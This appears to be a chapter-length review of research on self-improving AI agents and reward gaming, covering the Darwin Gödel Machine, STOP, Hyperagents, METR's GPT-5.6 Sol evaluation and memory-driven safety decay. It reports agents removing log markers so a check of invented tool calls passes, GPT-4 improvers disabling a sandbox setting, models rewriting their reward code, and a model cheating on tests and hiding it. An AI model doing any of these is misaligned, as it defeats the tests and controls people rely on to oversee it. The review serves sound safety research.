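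*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model never changes. The scaffold is Python code, so improving it is another coding task for the agent.

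In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent studies logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, mainly to see whether it can still edit code. Children that can are tested on more tasks, up to 200 for the strongest.

Any child agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

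Agents could not change how the system kept the archive or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues describe the editable part as the agent's own code, but in their ethics statement they limit changes to that code "and evaluation harnesses", so the boundary may have been less clear. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the program rewrite the procedure that produces its changes.

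### How much the agents improved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot run shows how a search can overstate the improvement of the agent it selects. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points, about a third smaller. This can happen without any agent cheating, because a search that tests dozens of agents on the same 50 tasks and picks the best will tend to pick one that was lucky on those tasks. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks the search had used.

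Most of the improvement was probably real, because it carried over to tests that had played no part in the search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both agents, the first scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best scored 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

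The useful changes were fairly ordinary. One swapped a tool that overwrote whole files for a tool that replaced a chosen piece of text, and others had the agent try a task several times and pick the best attempt. In a control run where the first agent made all the changes, rather than improved versions of it, progress slowed early.

The design assumes that an agent better at coding will also be better at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent may not produce the strongest descendants. Edmonds had a similar problem when he scored his operators only by their immediate children.

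### A perfect score without a solution

When its log of earlier work grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as plain text without running anything. In one example it listed six passing tests, none of which had run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university laboratory, says that the agent later mistook these false logs for proof that its code had passed.

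Sakana AI describes the false logs as the agent hacking its reward function. That description fits poorly, because the benchmark ran its own tests and didn't rely on the agent's account. But the attempt to fix the problem led to a clear case of evaluation tampering.

Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of reducing false claims of tool use. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. When the model invented a tool call, it tended to imitate the log, including the markers. The researchers therefore searched the model's own text for markers, since any marker there meant the model had invented a tool call.

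Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn one point for a log with no invented tool use, then up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

Over 150 rounds, agent 96 reached 1.67 without gaming the score. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several fixes, such as deleting claimed tool results when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. The second change removed the markers from the log and recorded the same information in another format. The model could still invent tool calls, but it had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing.

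Like H59, agent 114 falsified a record, but it did so by removing true entries instead of adding false ones. The agent had no access to the checking code, but it could edit the code that wrote the markers, which was part of its scaffold. A protected meta-level like Lenat's would have had to cover that code as well.

The archive recorded every change along with the agent it came from, which Sakana AI says let the developers catch the behaviour quickly. The company also says more work is needed to stop agents from attempting it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it, which is close to what Lenat did.

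The change looks like routine tidying, and the only explanation given in a comment in the new code is that it uses a structured format instead of text markers. The agent couldn't see the check, so it may not have known what removing the markers would do, although it had an instruction to leave them alone. The search would have rewarded the edit whether or not the agent knew.

Sakana AI mentions "some cases" and the paper shows one, so the rate is unknown. The test was also small, with only three tasks. An agent that made up tool use in 30% of its tasks would get through three independent tasks without doing so about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues thought three were enough because an agent that makes up tool use in one task is likely to do it in others.

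### Training a model towards its own reward code

A single edit from a single search can't show how readily models change how they are scored. In an early controlled experiment, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models had never been trained to change that code.

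*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the models rewrote it anyway, in fewer than 1% of trials. The researchers then trained them not to game the earlier environments, and separately trained them to be harmless. Neither kind of training eliminated the behaviour.

Even a tampering rate well below 1% can matter in a self-modifying program, because the program makes many changes and keeps those that score well. If one edit in a thousand tampered with the score, a run of 80 edits would have about an 8% chance of containing one, and a run of 1,000 would have a 63% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the rate from Denison's experiment applies to agents that edit their scaffolds.

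A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues found that reasoning models gamed the specifications of their tasks, even though these models had not been through Denison's series of environments. Uuk and colleagues considered some of the study's prompts questionable and thought the researchers had varied them too little.

Uuk and colleagues judge this evidence "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the studies, not the likelihood of the behaviour. Neither study shows how often the behaviour would arise in ordinary use, without the special training or particular prompts. The assessment covers only models available up to mid-2025.

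### An audit of released runs

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering in the published records of several systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. They use "harness" to mean the scaffold together with the code that runs, scores, selects and records its variants.

Nobody knew which of the real edits were tampering, so the researchers first built a test with known answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert pairs of new edits into real changes. One edit in each pair broke a rule, for example by saving a false score. The other went in the same place and appeared to do the same job, but broke no rule.

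They then tried various language models as auditors and chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the real records. It found 74.9% of the planted tampering, wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits, and was cheap enough to use on every round of every run.

| System | What it changes | Rounds flagged | Where flagged edits clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agents, through a fixed designer program | 84.6% | Running the agent (42%) |
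| Hyperagents | Agents and the procedure for changing them | 73.6% | Scoring (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own scaffold | 63.1% | Record-keeping (30%) |
| ScientistOne | Research files and shared settings | 29.6% | Running the task (41%) |
| AFlow | Workflows for a language model | 18.3% | Scoring (38%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's final agents had an average of 3.5 flagged edits. In that system and Hyperagents, some edits from the first ten rounds survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds.

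False alarms may inflate these percentages. Suppose a change contains 15 harmless edits and the auditor has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. It will flag at least one of them 62% of the time, close to the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Ordinary edits may set off fewer false alarms, since the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. Wang and colleagues checked some of the auditor's findings by hand, but the rates in the table are still based on what a language model flagged.

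Their definition is also broader than evaluation tampering. It covers missing data, wrong attribution and unauthorised access, regardless of intent or whether the edit raised a score. A careless programmer would make some of these mistakes too. Running the same auditor on changes written by people would show how many flags to expect from ordinary programming.

Someone could test how much the flagged edits mattered by undoing them in a final agent and running it again with a scorer it had never been able to change. The transfer results already suggest that false records can't explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress, because a false entry about SWE-bench would not double an agent's score on Polyglot.

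### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also spoil an outside evaluation of an agent that doesn't modify itself. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

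In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done.

R&D World gives the three estimates that METR calculated:

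| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those four attempts are left out. The same results therefore put its time horizon below, above or at 20 hours, respectively.

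None of the treatments measures what the model can do without cheating. It might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible, so counting them all as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed the data from several of the longest tasks, which is one reason the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Running those tasks again with the loopholes closed would give a better estimate.

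METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which may have helped it find cheating that the final answers would not have revealed. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

### Ancestor credit in BALLAD

Language models now write heuristics in a newer version of Eurisko's search. The prompt gives a model a few existing heuristics, the model writes a new one as code, and a fixed program tests it. *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) describes a system that chooses which of several language models to call next. The system has to decide how much credit a model should get for a heuristic that another model later improves.

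BALLAD works this out from the family tree of the heuristics. It first compares a new heuristic's score with a baseline, the median of the best scores so far. If the new score is higher, the difference is the reward *r*. A model that wrote an ancestor *d* steps back receives

credit = γ*ᵈ* × *r*,

where γ is between 0 and 1. If the baseline is 90, the new heuristic scores 98 and γ is 0.5, the model behind each parent gets 4 points and the model behind each grandparent gets 2. Credit stops after a set number of generations, and old credit expires, so a model can't live off its early successes.

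The language models cannot write to this record. A fixed program chooses which heuristics go into each prompt and records them as the parents, and the router calculates credit from that list and the test scores. A heuristic therefore can't add its own name as a creator of something another heuristic produced, as H59 did.

A heuristic can still benefit from work it didn't contribute to, because every heuristic in the prompt counts as a parent of the new one, even if the model didn't use it. This resembles the free rider in Holland's bucket brigade, which gained by being active at the right moment.

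Models that the system calls more often have more chances to appear among the ancestors. BALLAD partly corrects for this by dividing a model's total credit by the logarithm of its number of calls. If the system has called one model 100 times and another 10 times, the first model's divisor is only twice as large. If the two are equally good and credit grows in proportion to calls, the first will still have five times as much credit after the correction.

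Verma and colleagues tested the value of ancestor credit by removing it. The average length rose from 6.233 to 6.281 for short routes through 50 places and from 10.685 to 10.714 for delivery routes, while the result on a packing problem was identical. They take this as support for the method, but they made only three runs of each version. Without ancestor credit, the standard deviations on the two route problems were 0.130 and 0.334, much larger than the differences, so the experiment shows that the method is workable but not that it helps.

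### When a model rates its own share of the work

In BALLAD a fixed program works out the credit, but a company could also ask a model to rate its own contribution.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers a claim by Anthropic, which develops Claude, about how much of its code Claude writes. A company can easily check its version records to see who wrote a piece of code. Deciding who led a project is harder, because someone has to weigh who chose the question, planned the work and corrected the mistakes.

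Suppose a model rated its company's research projects and concluded that it had led 5% of them in January and 25% in July. These figures wouldn't necessarily be too high just because the model rated its own work. It might overrate work that resembles its own, but it might also give people credit for routine approval. To check the ratings, independent researchers could rate a random sample of projects from both months by the company's definitions, without seeing the dates or the model's ratings. With 400 projects from July, the margin of error from sampling would be about four percentage points either way. If the researchers put the July share at 15%, that would be evidence that the model had overstated its role, while a figure near 25% would support its ratings.

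They would need to see the original messages and code changes as well as any summaries. If the model had written the summaries and overstated its own part, a careful outsider who read only those would repeat the mistake. If the company had switched to a newer model between the two ratings, re-rating the January projects with the newer one would also show whether the change of rater caused part of the rise.

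Developers are also letting evaluators change. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improvement loop can be only as good as whatever it uses in place of human judgment. It describes research agents that rewrite their own grading criteria, and a framework in which the criteria evolve alongside the agents. Minsky's worry about a machine that learns from rewards it gives itself applies directly to these designs.

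### Why a language model differs from Eurisko

A language model can read about its evaluator. Zhang and colleagues found that their agents gamed the score more often when the agents could see the checking functions, so the researchers hid those functions, though they gave no rates. Eurisko showed nothing comparable, because H59 had no plan. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an account of 123 rounds of robot learning, similarly reports that the way the system described its own acceptance tests affected the agent's proposals far more than how hard the agent thought.

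A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. Avida's programs did this by responding to particular input numbers, while a model could pick up clues from ordinary text. The evidence that older models can recognise tests is mixed. Uuk and colleagues found that, on balance, studies of models available up to mid-2025 were evidence against situational awareness, which includes knowing whether one is being tested. In the strongest study, the models failed the tasks. Some studies with positive results could not distinguish recognising a test from having memorised a public benchmark.

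A language model may also tend to game scores before it is built into an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine never retrained its language model, so any such general tendency must have been present from the start. Denison's experiment shows one way a model could acquire it, by learning milder forms of gaming first. Every agent built on that model would then share the tendency, whereas two copies of Eurisko with the same starting rules would each have had to arrive at a rule like H59 by chance.

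On the other hand, people can give a language model instructions and read the changes it makes, which are usually clearer than evolved Lisp. Agent 114 ignored its instruction, but its change was easy to understand once someone looked at it. Reviewers need time to read such changes, and The Next Web reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude now writes so much of it.

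### Are these ordinary specification errors?

Many of these failures have ordinary causes. According to the account of robot learning, the agent "did exactly what it was told, and it was told wrong things." Its evaluator relied on an imperfect model of the physical world. In one case, the robot scored so well in its starting state that the required improvement was zero, and the system accepted about two dozen changes after testing them only on situations the agent had already seen.

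*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when tests have a time limit, a program can get worse through a series of changes accepted as improvements, even without self-reference or any attempt to cheat. Suppose an agent has an hour for each of ten tasks. It solves four in that time and would solve five more if it had two hours. A new version solves five within the hour but can't solve the others at all. The measured score rises from four to five, while the number of tasks the agent can solve falls from nine to five. The remedy is to test with a longer limit from time to time.

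On this view, agent 114 exposed a badly designed check. The researchers had let an agent edit the code that produced the evidence against it, and a search that kept high-scoring agents exploited this. Years earlier, GenProg had deleted its file of correct answers, although it used no language model and had no understanding of what the file was for.

A faulty test explains a good deal of this, and fixing the test is the right first repair. It explains less when the model had correct instructions and could understand them. The researchers had told the agents to leave the markers alone, so only the score was wrong. A faulty test also doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol would try to hide what it had done, if The Decoder's description is accurate.

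Denison's models kept some of the behaviour after further training, which suggests that the tendency belongs to the model and not only to a particular test. But researchers had deliberately designed the training to lead the models towards it. A stronger experiment would be to take an ordinary model that had gamed one task, correct the fault, and give the model new tasks with different loopholes and a clear instruction not to use them. Better specifications would be enough if the gaming stopped, but if the model kept finding and using the new loopholes, its developers would have to change the model as well.

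## Language-model agents that damage their own code or memory

An agent can also damage itself while its score remains accurate. Many of Eurisko's edits to its own code introduced bugs, but a language model's edits should break a program less often.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tested self-improvement with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution to a task and a function that scores solutions, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so the researchers could run it on itself. They scored each new improver by the average score of the solutions it produced, and used the best one to generate the next round of improvers.

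The main task was to learn a hidden rule from noisy strings of bits. The improver's average score rose over three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. Before any self-editing, the improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%).

Some of GPT-3.5's improvers replaced text at random, with a low probability for each line. This did little harm to short solutions but more to the improver's own code, which was longer. At a 1% chance of damage per line, a 10-line program has a 90% chance of surviving intact, and a 100-line program has a 37% chance. Lenat had a similar problem with his page-long heuristics. When most edits did harm, an improver that returned the original unchanged could win, and progress stopped. Edmonds's do-nothing operators had spread for the same reason.

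GPT-4 sometimes removed a safeguard in the starting code, a setting that kept new programs inside a sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted code). In 10,000 trial edits, 0.42% of GPT-4's improvers appeared to run code outside the sandbox, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. When Zelikman and colleagues added a comment telling the model not to change the setting, GPT-4's rate was 0.46%, not significantly different. GPT-4's comments cited reasons such as efficiency. Selecting programs only by score does not penalize such an edit unless it lowers the score.

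### How many edits work

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own scaffolds. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempted edits produced a working agent, and on Polyglot 75% did.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model, Kimi K3, rewrite the scaffold around a smaller model. To pass, an edit had to leave the program working and score no more than slightly below the version it replaced on 48 travel-planning tasks. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 18 of 26 edits passed, and for one with 9 billion, 3 of 10 did.

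Lenat published no success rate for Eurisko's edits to its own heuristics. The rates for its chip designs count devices, not changes to the program. The closest older figure is Johnson's for AM.

| System | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AM | A change gave something useful | 62.5%, falling to under 10% |
| Self-Taught Optimizer with GPT-3.5 | A whole run gained at least 3% | 12% |
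| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | The edited agent worked | 49% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | The edited agent worked | 75% |
| Scaffold for the 4-billion model | The edit passed a test that allowed small losses | 69% |
| Scaffold for the 9-billion model | The edit passed the same test | 30% |

These percentages measure different things. An agent can work without improving on its parent, so 49% would overstate the hit rate. The damage from a failure also differs. AM usually added a new concept beside the old ones, so a bad concept wasted time but left the rest intact, whereas an edit to a scaffold can replace correct code.

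The share of edits that raised the score would be a better match for AM's figure. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's working edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 56% of the working agents, or 27% of all attempts, scored higher than their parents. Some of those probably did so by chance, because the system evaluated each agent only once. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

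This is still better than Eurisko's record with its own code, but it doesn't explain how the system's best score rose from 20% to 50%. He simulated the run using edits that had no effect on average, while keeping the measured spread of their effects and the system's rules for choosing parents. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%. Selection could therefore have produced the whole rise from edits that were no better than neutral on average. He took the simulation's settings from the same logs, so the result doesn't confirm that the rise happened this way.

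The logs also make it possible to test whether the edits responded to what the model had read. For most edits, the system picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random and showed a model the log from that task. An edit that responded to the log should usually be more likely to repair that task than the parent's other failed tasks, even if the fix was general, unless the failures all had the same cause. Of 145 such edits, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

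### Repairs that break other answers

An edit can also fix the error it targets and still do harm. In a controlled experiment by He, a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. With the new instructions, the model answered that question correctly 52% of the time and the other questions it had failed 27% of the time. But the rewrites lowered its overall score by an average of 19 percentage points, and only 4 of 27 beat the original instructions.

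The original instructions produced 143 right answers and 37 wrong ones. On average, a rewrite repaired 28% of the wrong answers and broke 31% of the right ones, so it gained about 10 and lost about 44. An edit can break more in a program that already works well. In tests where He planted errors in the instructions beforehand, the model had an obvious fault to fix, and its rewrites raised the score by an average of 5.4 points.

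Much of the damage came from changes to one line, which told the model to keep its reasoning short and finish with the answer in a set format. Most rewrites of the original instructions changed this line. More than half of the newly broken answers failed on form, for example because the model reached its length limit before answering. In a later experiment, fixed code supplied the line, and the average loss shrank to one point or less. Other things also changed between the experiments, so the line may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports locking the parts that every task depends on.

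### Editing the editor

Eurisko's attempts to edit its control loop always caused bugs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's edits to itself can change how it makes later edits, and this seems to have helped. On SWE-bench, the share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. In the control run, where the original agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%. No evidence was found that better agents made more useful edits, but they were more likely to produce code that worked, perhaps because the original agent had trouble with scaffolds that no longer resembled its own.

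*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made more of the improvement procedure editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed step that used the logs to determine what the next edit should do. In the new system, each program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can change its own prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

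The researchers fixed the language model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of rounds, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. The programs could change how they proposed edits but were not supposed to change how the system judged them. The audit by Wang and colleagues flagged many scoring edits in this system, so the programs may have changed the judging anyway, although some of those edits may have affected only the agents' own records of their scores.

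One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. The system reached a median accuracy of 71% on new papers, compared with 0% when the original meta agent made all the edits. This gap overstates how much better the system was at judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. In a second task, designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the system scored 0.372, compared with 0.213 when the original meta agent made all the edits.

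A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the editing procedure improved. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on those two tasks and had them write programs for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the meta agents held fixed, median accuracy rose from zero to 62% in 50 rounds. The median stayed at zero with the original meta agent and reached 10% when only the task agents were transferred. The starting program again had the wrong output format, which makes the gain look larger. When the researchers allowed 200 rounds and let the meta agents keep changing, the transferred programs reached 64% and the original one reached 61%, which was not a significant difference. The transferred meta agents made early progress faster, but there is little evidence that they raised the final accuracy.

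Some meta agents added a history of scores and a file of conclusions for later versions to read. One file recorded that accuracy on the paper task had fallen from 61% in generation 64 to 52% in generation 66 because one of the system's own edits had made the agent accept 94% of papers. The meta agent diagnosed this and wrote stricter grounds for rejection. Another correction for excessive acceptance raised accuracy from 49% to 63%. Such repairs were possible because the fixed evaluator kept scoring each version.

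In a separate experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which is closer to what Eurisko tried with its loop. Starting from random choice, they invented rules that balanced choosing high scorers against choosing neglected agents. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, and none of the differences was significant. So the agents could edit part of the control loop without wrecking the system, but their rules did no better than the one people had already written. The experiment does not show that most such edits were sound, because programs that failed to run never joined the archive.

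### Damage that task scores miss

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm that ordinary task scores don't measure. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench and saved strategies from its earlier attempts. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the language model itself had not changed.

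Damage through memory can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one simulation, with ten test questions every ten rounds, so it doesn't show how common such collapses are.

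Eurisko limited the harm from overly broad lessons by enforcing its bans on certain edits only some of the time. Shao and colleagues tried a similar remedy, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, but its refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%.

Rearranging an agent's steps can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve a coding workflow that began as a single request for an answer. The best version made three separate attempts and chose one of them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although no step in the new workflow looked dangerous. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 4.8% of the time (0.363³). This is close to the measured rate. Real attempts at the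 same request are unlikely to be independent, but the final step did tend to favour more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful.

Agents also stored faulty tools. In 25 test cases, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack archives and later use it on an archive designed to write files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely on average. A comparison with agents that wrote a new tool each time would show how much of this came from reuse.

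Stored lessons can harm ordinary work too. In Tian and colleagues' experiment with the larger model, a file of lessons increased the share of travel plans with many claims that the agent's research did not support. The overall score still rose from 0.305 to 0.390 over the run, so anyone checking only the score would have missed the problem.

### Tests before adoption

The weakest test checks only that a new version runs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that uses this test. The system catches crashes but never compares the scores of the old and new versions, so harm to other tasks may go undetected until those tasks appear in a later batch. The paper predicts that weaker models will be at greater risk, although its example of a misguided edit comes from a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

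*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter rule. Every edit was tested on two sets of tasks and accepted only if it raised the score on at least one set and lowered it on neither. The model could read records of its failures from the first set but not the second. Scores on both sets improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and in one case the pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. These gains are partly a result of the rule, because the second set was also used to decide which edits to keep. A third set not used to choose edits would give a fairer measure.

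A harmful edit can pass even this test by chance. Suppose an edit lowers the true score on both sets by one point, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of three points. The edit then has about a 37% chance of looking harmless on one set and a 14% chance on both. With ten such edits, the chance that at least one passes is 77%. Edits can also conflict. The published algorithm tests each edit separately, then merges all those that pass into the baseline for the next round. If two edits work alone but fail together, the next round starts from a damaged baseline.

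Tian and colleagues accepted edits that lowered the average score by up to 0.02, since they could not reliably distinguish such small drops from noise. Ten edits that each lowered the score by 0.015 could all pass, for a total loss of 0.15, about half of the smaller model's final score of 0.292. This did not happen in their runs, where the smaller model's score nearly doubled. They also retested the scaffold after each accepted edit, which corrected for lucky test results. But each new score became the baseline for the next edit, so a series of small losses could still pass. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would catch this, as Ofria's comparison with ancestors did in Avida.

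### Archives, rollback and fixed loops

An archive limits the harm from a bad edit because the search can return to an earlier version. The Self-Taught Optimizer kept only one improver at a time, so a bad edit could lead to worse ones. Without an archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine never scored above 23.3% on SWE-bench in 80 rounds, compared with 50% in the main run. The run without an archive also replaced every parent with its latest working child, whatever the child scored, so the difference reflects the loss of selection as well as of old versions. An archive does little about a hidden flaw in a high-scoring agent, because the system will keep choosing that agent as a parent and its children may inherit the flaw.

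Rollback can restore an earlier version only after a person or a test has detected the damage, and it requires a copy of everything that changed. Restoring only the customer-service agent's code would leave the refund lesson in its memory. Going back to its memory from round 50 would remove that lesson and anything useful it had learned since, but it would not recover the refunds the company had already paid.

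A fixed outer loop keeps testing and restarting agents after one has broken itself. In the experiment with editable parent selection, keeping the selection rule fixed caused no measurable loss, which weakens Miller and Drexler's objection that such a lock gives up too much flexibility, at least for parent selection. But a fixed loop can detect only what its tests measure, so the coding agent that lost nearly half its refusals could still have passed any test of its ability to fix bugs.

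Adding malicious requests to the acceptance test would have caught that loss, but not the refund problem, because the agent's memory changed later, while it was serving customers. To catch that, someone would have to keep testing the agent during use, with a copy of its current memory. In the simulation, checking every ten rounds was enough to find the collapse, but by then the agent could have been giving unjustified refunds for several rounds.
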